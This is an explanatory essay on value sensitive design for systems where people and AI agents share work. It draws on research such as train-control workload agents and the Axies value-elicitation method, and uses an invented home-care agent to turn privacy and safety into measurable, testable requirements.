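# Designing human values such as safety and privacy into systems where people and AI agents work together

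## What it means to build a value into a shared human-agent system

Designing for human values means deciding what a technology should protect among the things people care about, and then building it to do so. The practice developed around ordinary software such as web browsers and office systems, and now extends to systems in which people share a task with software agents or robots. In these systems, someone must decide who sees which information, who may act, and whom the agent asks first. Each choice favours some values over others, even if the designer never thought about values.

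### Agents and the people who work with them

An agent is software or a robot that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with some independence. Many recent agents run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems* (Pesare, Hose and colleagues, 2026) lists three features of these agents: they act without step-by-step instruction, break a broad goal into ordered sub-tasks, and use tools such as databases to carry them out. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents with chatbots. If a programmer asks a chat assistant to fix a bug, it returns a patch for the programmer to inspect. An agent reads the code, edits the files, runs the tests and commits the result under the programmer's credentials, with few points at which anyone could step in.

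A collaborative agent system consists of one or more people and one or more agents sharing a task, plus the rules and interfaces that connect them. Definitions in the language-model literature are a little narrower. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) describes a framework in which people and agents interact to accomplish tasks. The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) adds that people provide information the agent lacks, give feedback on its output, and control it, including by stopping it. Neither definition includes the rules and interfaces, but much of what a designer can do for privacy or safety is done through them, by setting permissions, choosing defaults or wording alerts.

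The following example and all its figures are invented. A home-care agent serves a client who lives alone, her daughter, and a visiting nurse. It reminds the client to take her medicine twice a day, schedules visits, and passes on news.

### Values, and what resembles them

*Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning) gives the usual starting definition of a value, which is whatever a person or group considers important in life. Its examples range from friendship to morning tea. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) points out that some people find it important to treat others differently because of race or gender, which does not make discrimination valuable. So there is also a stricter, moral sense, in which a value is something people have good reason to consider important. The daughter in the example may think it important to know everything her mother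 does all day, which makes it a value in the broad sense. But a designer cannot determine whether she has good reason to want it just by asking her.

In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 172 papers and found that researchers often use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. They suggest keeping the three apart. Values are the most general. People form goals from their values in a particular situation, and their preferences rank the options open to them. For the client, independence is a value, managing the evening pill without help is a goal, and a spoken reminder instead of a phone call is a preference. A designer who writes down only "no phone calls" loses the reason for it and will not know what the agent should do if the speaker breaks.

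Software quality attributes are also different from human values. Usability, for instance, describes how well a system works for its user, including whether it is easy to learn, consistent, and tolerant of errors. Friedman and colleagues cite usability researcher Jakob Nielsen's hypothetical system that detects benefit fraud by asking applicants many personal questions and checking the answers for inconsistencies. Such a system could be very usable and still offend people's sense of privacy.

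Security is best treated in the same way, as a quality attribute that serves privacy, although Pesare and colleagues list it as a value. Strong encryption keeps strangers out of the client's records, but it doesn't stop a correctly working agent from sending them to a daughter whom the client would rather not tell.

Friedman and colleagues offer a working list of thirteen values that system design often affects, among them privacy, trust, autonomy, accountability and calmness. Safety is not listed separately, but it fits within what they call human welfare. Satisfaction is also missing, and it is harder to treat as a value because it is a person's judgment of a system, and people can be pleased with a system that serves them badly.

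### Whether a design can carry a value

Designing for values makes sense only if a design can affect them. Friedman and colleagues defend what they call an interactional position: a technology's features make some activities easy and others hard, and so support some values more readily than others, but the outcome depends on its users' goals. A screwdriver, for example, is good for turning screws, passable as a pry bar and useless as a pillow. An online calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail makes accountability within an organisation easy and privacy difficult, even if nobody intends harm.

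A designer can therefore embed a value in a system and users can still fail to realise it. According to Van de Poel, embedded values are more likely to be realised in use, for example because they result when people use the system as originally planned. But people often depart from the plan. Suppose the home-care agent lets the client pause all updates to her daughter. This design supports privacy, but the client still has none if the daughter set up the system and never mentioned the pause button, or if the daughter logs in as her mother.

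Some people reject the idea that values can be built into a system, because they think technology is neutral and only its uses are good or bad. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, observes that people assert this far more often than they argue for it. The main exception is the philosopher Joseph Pitt, whose argument Miller reconstructs in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* Pitt argues that if artifacts contained values in any interesting sense, we could find those values by examining the artifacts. Since we cannot, he concludes that either artifacts contain no values or the claim that they do is trivial.

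Pitt argued against a famous story, told by Langdon Winner, about the low bridges over the Long Island parkways. According to Winner, the planner Robert Moses had them built low so that buses could not pass, which kept Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches. Historians dispute the story, and Miller accepts it only for the sake of argument. Pitt points out that the blueprint gives a height for the bridge and a depth for the roadbed, with nothing to mark the first number as a value and the second as mere engineering. He asks of the finished structure, "But where are the values—do they have colors?" As a fallback, he argues that every human decision involves values, so calling technology value-laden for that reason doesn't distinguish it from anything else people make decisions about.

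Miller answers the first point by broadening what counts as looking for values in an artifact. Design documents sometimes state the values, and where they do not, one can ask what a feature is for. If a value-laden function needs a certain physical feature, and nothing else reasonably explains the feature, Miller would say that the artifact embodies the value. His example is a city bench with bars that divide it into single seats and so stop homeless people from sleeping on it. He answers the charge of triviality by arguing that values built into artifacts can outlast the decisions behind them. The New York subway's stairs and narrow platforms still shut out people with disabilities, and rebuilding it for access would be close to impossible.

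Heyndels agrees with Miller's conclusion but finds Miller's argument for it unconvincing. He thinks Pitt goes wrong earlier, by describing artifacts in purely physical terms. People make artifacts to do something, so no one can properly describe an artifact as an artifact without mentioning its function. Researchers can identify functions empirically, as biologists and social scientists do, and can identify values through those functions. This reply seems the better fit for software, because physical properties don't help describe a permission setting, and it is hard to say what one is without saying who it stops from doing what.

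Pitt's worry about responsibility is still worth taking seriously, however. He thought that talk of values in machines gives people an excuse to blame the machine. Miller replies that calling machines neutral also gives people an excuse, since arms dealers like to say that they merely supply neutral tools. Both excuses are easy to make with agents, because the user can say that the agent did it and the developer can say that the user switched it on. Anyone who says that a design supports or hinders a value should therefore mean that the people who chose the design are responsible for that effect.

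### Value sensitive design

The best-known method for building values into technology is value sensitive design (VSD), which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed in the field of human-computer interaction. Van de Poel dates it from the 1980s, while the project's *About VSD* page places the pioneering work in the 1990s. VSD aims to account for values throughout the design process, using three kinds of investigation. Conceptual investigations identify who is affected and which values are at stake, and clarify what those values mean. Empirical investigations study the people concerned through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments. Technical investigations examine how a technology's properties help or hinder a value, or build new mechanisms to support it.

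An early project on web cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, used all three. Friedman and her collaborators first broke the concept of informed consent into five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then evaluated releases of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer from 1995 to 1999 against those criteria. Some things had improved by 1999, but a newly installed browser still accepted every cookie without telling the user. So the team redesigned the open-source Mozilla browser, adding a sidebar that listed each cookie as it arrived, with those from third parties in red. While trying out the redesign, they found that people who face too many requests for consent grow numb and start answering by rote. This empirical finding led them to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, to the original concept. Anyone designing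 an agent that asks permission before it acts will face the same problem with repeated requests.

VSD also considers indirect stakeholders, who are affected by a system even though they do not use it, alongside direct stakeholders, who use the system or its output. Friedman and colleagues describe a study of office screens that showed a live view of a public plaza. The office workers were direct stakeholders, and the people crossing the plaza, who did not know they were on display, were indirect stakeholders. The researchers surveyed 750 of these passers-by and interviewed 30. More women than men expressed concern about their privacy, whether the image went to a nearby office or to Tokyo. In the home-care example, the client, the daughter and the nurse are direct stakeholders, while a friend whose coffee visit the agent may record is an indirect stakeholder.

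VSD is one of several related approaches. Van de Poel uses "design for values" as an umbrella term for every approach that builds morally important values into design systematically and from early on. Privacy by design does this for privacy alone. Value-based engineering, which he associates with Sarah Spiekermann's work, has much the same purpose as VSD and developed alongside it in another field.

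Researchers applied VSD to browsers before they applied it to agents. *A Value-Sensitive Design Approach to Intelligent Agents* (Umbrello and De Bellis, 2018) proposed VSD as a starting framework for artificial agents and named safety and privacy among the values to consider, while allowing that another method might prove better. More recently, Ma and colleagues have used VSD to study what people report about an agent they already live with.

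### What changes when an agent shares the work

An ordinary program does little until its user acts, and the interactional position of Friedman and colleagues assumes that a person is operating the system. An agent acts between the user's instruction and the result, so, as Ma and colleagues put it, "a value can be realized while the user is away." Values can also be lost during that time. A chatbot that misreads a request gives a poor answer, but an agent that misreads one may open files its user never meant to expose or delete work that no one can recover.

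A shared agent also holds several people's information at once. McKinlay and colleagues note that a social care robot may need to act on quite different values with a patient, a care professional and a family member, and to switch between them from one decision to the next. Keeping each person's information separate is difficult. Pesare and colleagues argue that once a detail has passed from one part of a system to another, it can influence later steps, and that a filter on the final message cannot reliably detect or undo that influence. Suppose the nurse records a new diagnosis, and the agent schedules extra visits because of it. A message telling the daughter that the nurse will come more often contains no medical information, but she will still infer that the patient has a new health problem.

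A shared system also divides authority and responsibility. Pesare and colleagues write that when many agents jointly produce an outcome, responsibility for it becomes diluted and hard to trace. Adding people does not obviously help. For example, the client could miss her evening dose even though everyone involved, including the agent, did something defensible. She might have dismissed the reminder because she was on the phone, while the daughter had muted her alerts for a meeting, the nurse assumed the daughter would call, and the agent logged everything correctly.

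One small design choice, what the daughter sees, involves all of these considerations. In one version, her phone shows a full record, with the time of each dose and visit and the name of each visitor. In another, the agent contacts her only when a dose is two hours late (an invented figure). A busy person skimming the full record may overlook a missing entry, even though that version looks safer. In the second version, silence could mean that all is well or that the agent has lost its connection. A daily message confirming that the reminders are running would remove the ambiguity and reveal almost nothing about the client's day.

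Privacy partly favours the sparse version. Friedman and colleagues describe an older person who is happy for her family to know that she has company, so that they do not worry, but does not want them to know who it is. She might, for example, have a new friend she would rather not tell them about. A design that offers only "share visits" or "hide visits" does not give her that choice. Satisfaction is also hard to design for, because the daughter may prefer the full record, which her mother may like least. If the mother dislikes it enough to unplug the agent, she also loses the safety it provides.

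Friedman and colleagues mention an office notification service whose designer settled a similar question with a rule that one person's wish for privacy overrode the group's wish to know what that person was doing. In an office, such a rule may lead to a missed conversation. A missed dose can do much more harm, so the home-care agent would probably need an exception, and somebody would have to decide what triggers it and whether the client can refuse.

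## Finding out whose values are at stake

Before designers can build values into a system, they have to find out whom the system affects and what those people care about. In value sensitive design, they usually list the direct and indirect stakeholders, collect the harms and benefits each group might experience, name the values behind them, and check the result with the people concerned.

### From stakeholders to values

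Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, recommend drawing up a first list of stakeholders by reasoning alone, then correcting it through contact with real people. Listing roles instead of individuals helps, because one person can have several roles. An urban planner who uses a simulation to compare transport plans is a direct stakeholder at work. If she also lives in the area, she is an indirect stakeholder too, because the plan will affect her.

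Indirect stakeholders are harder to list because a system's effects can spread a long way. Friedman and colleagues suggest naming as many groups as possible, then prioritizing groups the system affects strongly, especially where there is a moral issue, and large groups it affects somewhat. For the home-care agent, a designer might add the nurse's other clients, who have no account but whose appointments move whenever the agent reschedules a visit.

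Some harms clearly involve a particular value, as an invasion of privacy does, but other effects take more thought to connect to values. A robot's companionship, for example, benefits a person's psychological welfare but also raises questions about accountability and identity. In the home-care example, a log of the nurse's visits reassures the daughter that someone came, but it would also let the nurse's employer time her visits to the minute. The designer should therefore list the nurse's privacy and autonomy as well as the client's safety.

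Some stakeholders are hard to hear from even after designers have identified them. Employees with little control over a system may not feel safe criticising it, so designers need to give them a way to contribute with as little risk as possible. People who cannot take part themselves need a representative from their own group or, failing that, an advocate. If the client had dementia, the advocate should probably not be her daughter, the obvious choice, because the daughter has her own interest in what the agent reports.

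Designers have values too, and they can add these to the list without noticing. Friedman and colleagues describe a team that built a large simulation of land use and transport. The designers leaned towards protecting the environment, but the team had committed to treating environmental and economic concerns even-handedly. It scheduled regular design reviews to keep to that commitment.

### Ways of asking

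Most people find it hard to state their values when asked directly, so the main methods give them something concrete to react to.

A value scenario is a short story about a technology in use. Unlike an ordinary design scenario, it follows the effects on people who do not use the technology and imagines what happens when many people have it for a long time. Scenarios are useful when the technology does not exist yet. Researchers studying phone apps that let parents monitor teenagers wrote their own scenarios before speaking to any families, to explore what such an app might do. In another project, homeless young people wrote scenarios about mobile phones and safety, and their stories showed the researchers what mattered to them.

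Interviews work better once people have a definite feature to judge. A typical question, adapted to the home-care agent, is "Is it all right or not all right that the agent tells your daughter who visited?" The interviewer then asks why. When two values conflict, the interviewer can describe two people with opposing views and ask whose view is closer to the client's own. The interviewer can also vary one detail at a time. In a study of public records, researchers asked people how comfortable they would be if others could search the records by state, by city, by neighbourhood and by home address. The interviewer could similarly ask the client how comfortable she would be with her daughter knowing that someone came, that a friend came, and which friend it was.

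Rough physical models help when people would struggle to imagine the options. Researchers working on the security of implanted heart devices showed patients mock-ups that included a bracelet printed with the device's password and a tattoo that encoded it. Patients could then say which they would be willing to live with. When people already have an agent at home, their reports of using it can also show which values are at stake.

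In co-design, stakeholders help make the design as well as comment on it. *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* (Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot, 2024) sets out three activities for designing conversational agents. In each, the development team and the outside stakeholders work separately and then combine their results. First, the developers write cards describing what the technology can do, and the stakeholders write cards describing value scenarios. Together they match capabilities to the scenarios they serve and see which cards are left over. Next, the stakeholders identify and rank the values in the matched pairs while the developers draft requirements from them, and the whole group decides which requirements to keep. Finally, both sides draft conversations, act them out and discuss the differences.

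The last activity seems particularly useful for a home-care agent, because a client with no opinion about "autonomy" may still feel strongly about a machine that asks her twice whether she has taken her pill. Sadek and colleagues proposed an evaluation but did not report results. They planned to have the agent's target users compare a script from the workshop with one by an independent designer who had the same brief but not the framework. They also left open how large language models affect the method. An agent that composes its own replies will not follow a script, so the acted conversations would work better as examples of good and bad behaviour than as a specification.

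### An electronic partner for train controllers

*Value sensitive design of automated workload distribution support for traffic control teams* (Harbers and Neerincx, 2014) applies the procedure to an agent that shares information within a team. ProRail, which controls train traffic in the Netherlands, has thirteen regional control centres and a national one. In a regional centre, each controller is responsible for a section of the network, such as one station. Software runs the traffic on ordinary days, but during a large disruption controllers usually switch it off and direct the trains by hand. Some are then overloaded while their colleagues have little to do. The colleagues rarely step in, partly because they cannot tell how busy the others are and partly because controllers ask for help late.

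The researchers planned to give each controller an electronic partner, a software agent that represents the controller to the rest of the team. A monitor would estimate the controller's cognitive load and emotional state, and the electronic partner would decide what to pass on, when and to whom. For example, it might send everything to the team leader continuously, or it might send only the cognitive load, only to colleagues who had time to help, and only with the controller's permission.

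Harbers and Neerincx held a two-hour workshop with four ProRail employees to find the values at stake. Three were computing specialists who developed new systems, and the fourth coordinated research. None was a train controller or team leader. After an introduction to value sensitive design and the monitor, the participants discussed who the stakeholders were, what those people valued, and how the monitor would affect each value. The researchers adapted an existing method that starts from harms and benefits so that it started from values, to keep attention on the people rather than the system's details.

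The participants named two direct stakeholders, the monitored controller and the team leader. They also named nine indirect ones:

- other controllers on duty
- controllers doing preparation or evaluation work
- controllers on the next shift
- the regional traffic controller
- the leader of safety operations
- train drivers
- transport companies
- travellers
- broadcast

The division between direct and indirect stakeholders soon became doubtful. When the participants explained the monitor's effects, they assumed that colleagues would also receive workload information, which would make those colleagues direct stakeholders. It is easy to mistake people who receive information from an agent for indirect stakeholders, but anyone who receives a message is using the system, even if somebody else set it up.

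The participants expected the monitor to support most of the values they had listed. Controllers would gain insight into their own work, and colleagues would know when to help and when to leave someone alone. But the participants thought it would hinder trust, privacy and power, and could help or harm recognition and team spirit. In nearly all their explanations, they assumed that everyone would see most of the data. Harbers and Neerincx therefore asked how much less the agent could share without losing the benefits, and the answer differed for each recipient.

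The monitored controller should see his own measurements continuously. He should also be able to switch the display off, in case someone looks over his shoulder, and to inspect the data later. Colleagues need only an occasional message that he could use help or should not be disturbed. This greatly reduces the harm to his privacy and stops team members from watching each other all day, although it leaves them less to be curious about and makes the team a little less open. The team leader was the difficult case, because the participants saw only benefits for the leader in receiving information, and more of it would probably serve the leader better at the controller's expense. Harbers and Neerincx suggested a compromise, such as sharing workload data only occasionally, during a disruption, or with the controller's consent. They recommended that the agent be able to adapt what it tells the leader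 to the situation and to both people's preferences.

The rule is sensible, but the researchers inferred it from what four office employees thought controllers would want. The participants said that a similar workshop with controllers and team leaders would be valuable. Other research also suggests caution about using such stand-ins. *What Makes a Good Home-Based Nocturnal Seizure Detector?* cites a study in which researchers and users of a new wastewater treatment technology disagreed about what counted as a risk and who was responsible for side effects. Harbers and Neerincx also found that value sensitive design gave them no structured way to get from a list of values to a design, so they worked informally.

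Harbers and Neerincx (2017) filled some of that gap in a later project, *Value sensitive design of a virtual assistant for workload harmonization in teams*. They added values to an existing engineering method and used it to build a prototype for train control. The prototype measured workload, informed team members about their own and each other's, and helped them redistribute tasks. Its design explicitly accounted for insight, helping others and privacy. A focus group judged it positively, which is encouraging, but a focus group cannot show whether the assistant evens out the work during a real disruption, or whether controllers still like it after their team leader has used it for a year.

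### General lists and lists for one setting

Workshop participants can easily overlook a value. A ready-made list reduces this risk, and it can help persuade an organisation that values belong in a technical project at all. But Friedman and colleagues warn that a list is always incomplete, and that designers may treat the values on it as more important than those left off.

General lists are also vague. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's influential list contains ten values: tradition, conformity, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism and benevolence. A town planning its energy supply would probably learn little by asking residents to choose between security and self-direction. It would learn more by asking them to choose between preserving the landscape and energy independence. *Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021) calls values like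 these context-specific, meaning that they apply to a particular context and are defined for it. On social media, for example, privacy might mean being able to control who collects and spreads information about you.

Axies is a method for producing such a list from a large collection of written opinions. Software chooses which opinions a small group of annotators read, and the annotators interpret them. The method has two phases.

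In the exploration phase, each annotator reads opinions one at a time and records the values that seem to lie behind them, giving each a name and some keywords. Nobody can read tens of thousands of comments, so a language model turns each opinion *o* into a vector M(*o*), a list of 768 numbers, such that opinions with similar meanings have similar vectors. It represents a value *v* by adding the vectors for its name *n* and its keywords *k*, and scaling the sum to length one:

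M(*v*) = (M(*n*) + Σ M(*k*)) / ‖M(*n*) + Σ M(*k*)‖

The software measures how far each unread opinion is from the nearest opinion the group has already seen or value the annotator has recorded, then shows the opinion with the greatest distance. This way, annotators see unusual views early instead of reading the same common complaint repeatedly. They stop when new opinions no longer change their lists.

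In the consolidation phase, the annotators pool their lists, and the software shows them pairs of values, starting with the most similar. For each pair, they merge the two values, reword them to make the difference clearer, or leave them alone. Finally, they write a defining goal for each value, stating what a person who holds it is trying to achieve.

Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022) extended the 2021 experiments from 60 people to 80 in *What values should an agent align with?* and added a comparison with Schwartz's list. Two groups of three annotators worked on 59,461 Dutch opinions about lifting Covid-19 restrictions and 3,221 about a municipality's energy policy. Exploration took each annotator a little over an hour per topic, and consolidation took each group up to two hours. Two graduate students with a policy background then rated how useful each value would be for making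 policy, and 72 online workers judged how clear the values were and used them to label opinions.

The raters found the Axies values significantly more useful in the context they were made for than either Schwartz's values or the Axies values from the other context, and the effects were large. The online workers also applied the Axies values to more opinions and agreed more often about which opinions each value fit. Their agreement on Schwartz's values was poor, reaching a "fair" level for only two of them. Agreement was fairly low for every list, however, so identifying the value behind a comment remains partly a matter of judgment.

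About 81% of the Axies values scored at least 4 out of 5 for clarity. The Covid-19 values were about as clear as those on Schwartz's list, but the energy values were significantly less clear. One energy value, "distrust", confused people, perhaps because its definition was about keeping government and big companies from solving citizens' problems for them.

Liscio and colleagues also report that the two groups produced consistent lists, since every value in one group's list matched at least one in the other's. This test was lenient, because it counted two values as a match if the workers had applied both to at least one opinion in a sample of 100. The annotators were also similar to one another, as all were researchers or graduate students working on values, aged 20 to 35 and living in the Netherlands. Nobody compared Axies with the same procedure without the software, so it is unclear how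 much the software's ordering of opinions contributes.

Axies would suit a company that runs home-care agents for thousands of households and has their comments on file, but it would do little for a single household. Liscio and colleagues note that the Covid-19 opinions they used came from residents and may not represent healthcare providers. A home-care company's comments might similarly come mostly from daughters and sons, because they are the ones who write to customer service.

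### Ethical theories as prompts

Questions from moral philosophy can also widen the search. In *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, Bednar and Spiekermann tested this with 71 master's students in information systems, many of whom probably had jobs in the field. Each student used three theories to analyse either an app for bicycle couriers, a smart teddy bear or a telemedicine platform. For utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, they listed every consequence they could imagine if the product became widespread. For virtue ethics, they considered how the product might affect people's character. For deontology, which starts from duties, they asked which personal maxims the product would foster or harm, counting only those they would want to be universal laws.

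The students produced 1,471 ideas, of which 1,264 concerned values or virtues. Utilitarianism led to the most of these (583), followed by virtue ethics (386) and deontology (295), but each theory led to between 74 and 79 different values. Utilitarian answers often repeated values that were already prominent in public debate, such as health and privacy. Virtue ethics answers included 44 of the 47 virtues in the whole collection. One worry was that a child with a constant digital companion might become less courageous. Deontological answers had the highest share of values that are good in themselves, such as equality and freedom.

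The theories shared some gaps. About half of all the ideas concerned the individual's own wellbeing, only about a tenth concerned society, and one, about greener cities, concerned the environment.

These results support using several theories together, though less strongly than they first appear to. People who are asked about character can be expected to name virtues. The students always applied deontology last, when they had already used up many of their ideas. Everyone applied all three theories, so there is no way to tell from the comparison how many of the same values they would have found without any philosophy. The students were also imagining other people's lives, so a designer would still need to check their ideas with actual couriers, parents and patients.

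### When people value the wrong things

Checking with stakeholders does not show whether their values are moral ones. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued that value sensitive design has no method for telling genuine moral values from people's "mere preferences, wishes, and whims". Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018) develop this objection in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*. A designer who infers what people should value from what they do value commits what philosophers call the naturalistic fallacy, even if everyone holds that value.

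Jacobs and Huldtgren propose that designers adopt an ethical theory, preferably a mid-level one. Very general principles, such as maximising utility, are too abstract to settle most practical cases. Reasoning only by comparison with earlier cases hides the principle that makes the cases alike. Mid-level principles, such as respect for autonomy, are more specific, and people who disagree about the foundations of ethics can often accept them. Each principle creates an obligation that holds unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger one. Designers then spell out what each principle requires in their setting. Jacobs and Huldtgren mention several suitable theories, including Beauchamp and Childress's principles of biomedical ethics, and leave the choice to the designers.

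Some designers of care technology already have a theory to work with. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* describes van Wynsberghe's version of value sensitive design for care robots, which builds on the ethics of care and its four elements: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness.

According to *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, Batya Friedman and David Hendry leave the choice of ethical theory open because moral discourse is "rife with disagreement", and they offer their list of values only as a starting point. They acknowledge that the list draws on both deontology and consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Disagreement about morality is a good reason not to make every designer a utilitarian, but it does not answer Manders-Huits, because a designer who adopts no theory still has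 to decide whether to act on a stakeholder's prejudice.

Van de Poel gives a better answer. He agrees that designers cannot accept stakeholders' values without scrutiny, but he does not want designers or their clients to decide alone which ones to pursue. He suggests that people could examine the expressed values through collective moral deliberation, while remaining open to values that nobody mentioned. He also notes that critics have accused the field both of lacking a moral basis and of assuming universal values too readily. He infers from this that designers work amid moral uncertainty, so he thinks the approach as a whole should not commit to one moral theory.

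A group can deliberate at length and still endorse a prejudice that all its members share. An ethical theory would give an outsider grounds for objecting. Yet Jacobs and Huldtgren concede that people rank and balance mid-level principles differently, so a theory does not remove the need to deliberate. Van de Poel objects to fixing one theory for the whole field, but Jacobs and Huldtgren want each team to choose its own, so the two proposals do not conflict on this point. A team could combine them by stating its principles at the start and then arguing with stakeholders about what those principles require.

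Suppose the daughter wants the agent to tell her the name of everyone who visits her mother. Interviews might show that she wants this very much, and that most daughters would. But under a principle of respect for autonomy, the mother decides who hears about her friends, unless a stronger obligation applies. Evidence that a visitor has been stealing from the mother might create such an obligation, but the strength of the daughter's wish would not.

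## Turning values into requirements that can be measured

Even if the design team accepts that the mother decides who hears about her friends, an engineer cannot build "respect her privacy" and a tester cannot check it. Van de Poel divides the remaining work into two steps. Conceptualisation clarifies what a value means, largely without regard to any particular setting. Specification turns the value into norms and design requirements for the setting at hand.

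### Deciding what the value means

Conceptualisation is necessary even for a value that everyone seems to understand already, such as privacy. Van de Poel shows why with the example of an e-health app. The moral and legal literature contains at least three conceptions of informational privacy, and each leads to a different app.

On the first conception, privacy is secrecy, so people have it as long as others do not know the information. The app should then collect only the personal data it needs to work, store the data anonymously if possible, and delete them after a time.

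Under the second definition, privacy is control, which means that people decide what to share, with whom and for what purpose, once they know how others will use it. An app built on this definition may collect far more data, but it needs an interface where users can make and revise those decisions, and a database that keeps track of them.

The third conception is contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy as information flowing according to the norms of its context. For example, most people think it appropriate to share medical data with their doctor but not with their employer. The designers have to establish such norms beforehand and build the app so it can regulate where data go.

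The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) gives a similar example from Nissenbaum. Designers of a hospital records system might protect privacy by letting authorised staff see only particular fields. A critic who understands privacy as control over information about oneself might instead give only the patient access by default. Both could truthfully say they had built in privacy. Democracy raises the same problem. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023), in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, point out that a social media platform for deliberative democracy needs a completely different architecture from one that serves another idea of democracy.

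Defining privacy as secrecy suits the home-care agent badly, because passing on news is part of its job. Defining it as control fits better, but a client who had to approve every message would probably soon do so without thinking, as people did with cookie notices. Contextual integrity lets the designers decide ordinary cases in advance. For instance, the agent can tell the nurse about missed doses and let the daughter know that her mother has had company. But this client may not share the expectations of most clients, so she also needs some control. A team can reasonably combine two conceptions of privacy if it writes down which one each requirement relies on.

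### The values hierarchy

Van de Poel proposes using a values hierarchy to specify requirements, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm says what should or should not be done in a given context for the sake of a value. In one of his examples, housing for hens, the value is animal welfare, and one norm is that a hen should have enough living space. The requirements include two that an inspector could check with a tape measure: at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area.

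Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, do the same for privacy. In one context, stakeholders might take privacy to mean informed consent, confidentiality and a right to have their data erased. Consent then becomes a requirement that people opt in, and confidentiality a requirement for homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Aizenberg and van den Hoven stress that requirements can be social as well as technical. An alert about a missed dose, for example, protects the client only if somebody has agreed to answer it.

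None of these steps is a logical deduction. Accepting the value of animal welfare doesn't commit anyone to 450 square centimetres rather than 600. Norms that capture privacy in one setting may be insufficient or irrelevant in another. Umbrello and Van de Poel write in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* that no route from a value to its requirements is exclusive or exhaustive. Somebody therefore has to defend each step. The hierarchy helps people find the step they disagree about. For example, the mother and daughter may both want safety and agree that someone should be told about a missed dose, but disagree about how late a dose must be to count as missed.

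A team can also read the hierarchy upwards, by asking of each requirement what it is for the sake of. Aizenberg and van den Hoven list four answers that Van de Poel distinguishes. The lower element may be

- a means to the higher one
- a goal whose achievement contributes to the higher one
- something that makes the higher one possible without itself contributing to it
- the removal of an obstacle

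Van de Poel also offers criteria for judging each step from value to norm to requirement. A norm should be an appropriate and sufficient response to the value. A requirement should be more specific than its norm about where it applies, what it aims at and what someone must do to achieve that. The overall test is whether meeting the requirements counts as an instance of respecting the value. *Governance by Glass-Box* (2019) sets a similar standard for AI systems, requiring norms comprehensive enough that fulfilling them counts as adhering to the value.

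Van de Poel's hierarchy for biofuels shows why the requirements under a norm must together be enough to satisfy it. One norm is to avoid raising food prices, and one requirement under it is that the fuel crop should not be edible. But an inedible crop can still take over fields that used to grow food, so the hierarchy also rules out competition for agricultural land.

The figures for hens are less convincing. 450 square centimetres is smaller than a sheet of A4 paper, which measures about 620. Whether that is enough space for a hen's welfare depends partly on what welfare means. It could mean that she can meet the needs she would have in natural conditions, or that she feels well, which a researcher might estimate from signs of stress. The Delft institute's article criticises the three-level diagram for leaving out conceptualisation, and proposes a fourth level for it. That seems right, because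 without it a disagreement about what welfare is can be mistaken for one about how much space hens need.

At the lecture the article describes, an audience member asked whether it would be better not to design a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question mattered but said his approach did not cover it. Aizenberg and van den Hoven describe a technique that could raise such questions early, by separating an activity's goal from what people gain by doing it together. When a nurse lifts a patient out of bed, the goal is to get the patient safely into a wheelchair, but lifting also builds a relationship, which can make the patient more honest about symptoms. Similarly, if the daughter's evening call about the pill is also how she and her mother keep in touch, replacing it with a reminder that works perfectly could still reduce their contact.

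A value hierarchy doesn't always produce measurable requirements. De Kanter, Van Daal and colleagues (2024), in *A value hierarchy for inclusive design of heart valve implants*, start from justice and work down through two layers of norms. Their first requirement is "design for difference", which means the implants should suit everyone who needs them. They note that age and sex, for instance, affect heart size, and that preliminary data suggest they may also affect how well the new valve tissue grows. But research on these effects is limited, so nobody can yet say which differences call for a separate version of the implant. Leaving the requirement qualitative is more honest than inventing a number, but engineers can't yet test a valve against it.

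### Two requirements for the home-care agent

The table works down from safety and from privacy to one requirement each. All its figures are invented.

| | Safety | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| **Meaning** | Freedom from preventable harm, here from missed medicine | Information flows in line with the norms of each relationship |
| **Norm** | Someone who can help should learn of a missed dose in time | The daughter may know that her mother had company, but not who it was unless her mother agrees |
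| **Requirement** | If the client has not confirmed a dose two hours after it was due, the system alerts the daughter, and then the nurse if the daughter does not respond within 15 minutes | Nothing the agent sends the daughter identifies a visitor without the client's consent |
| **Indicator** | Share of unconfirmed doses for which the daughter or nurse acknowledges an alert within two and a half hours of the due time | Share of conversations in which a reviewer can identify a visitor from the agent's messages |
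| **Threshold** | More than 99% | Less than 0.6% |
| **Test** | 300 staged missed doses in volunteer households, with no failures | 500 conversations in which a tester plays the daughter and asks about visitors, directly and indirectly, with no disclosures |
| **Owner** | Head of clinical safety | Head of the messaging team |

The thresholds determine how many trials the tests need. If the alerts worked only 99% of the time, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a clean run of 300 is fairly good evidence that the true rate is higher. If one alert failed, the team would need about 470 trials in total for equally strong evidence. By the same reasoning, 500 conversations without a disclosure make a disclosure rate above 0.6% unlikely, but they cannot show that the agent never discloses anything. These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble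 real use. Three hundred trials in ten homes with the same reliable internet connection would be much weaker evidence.

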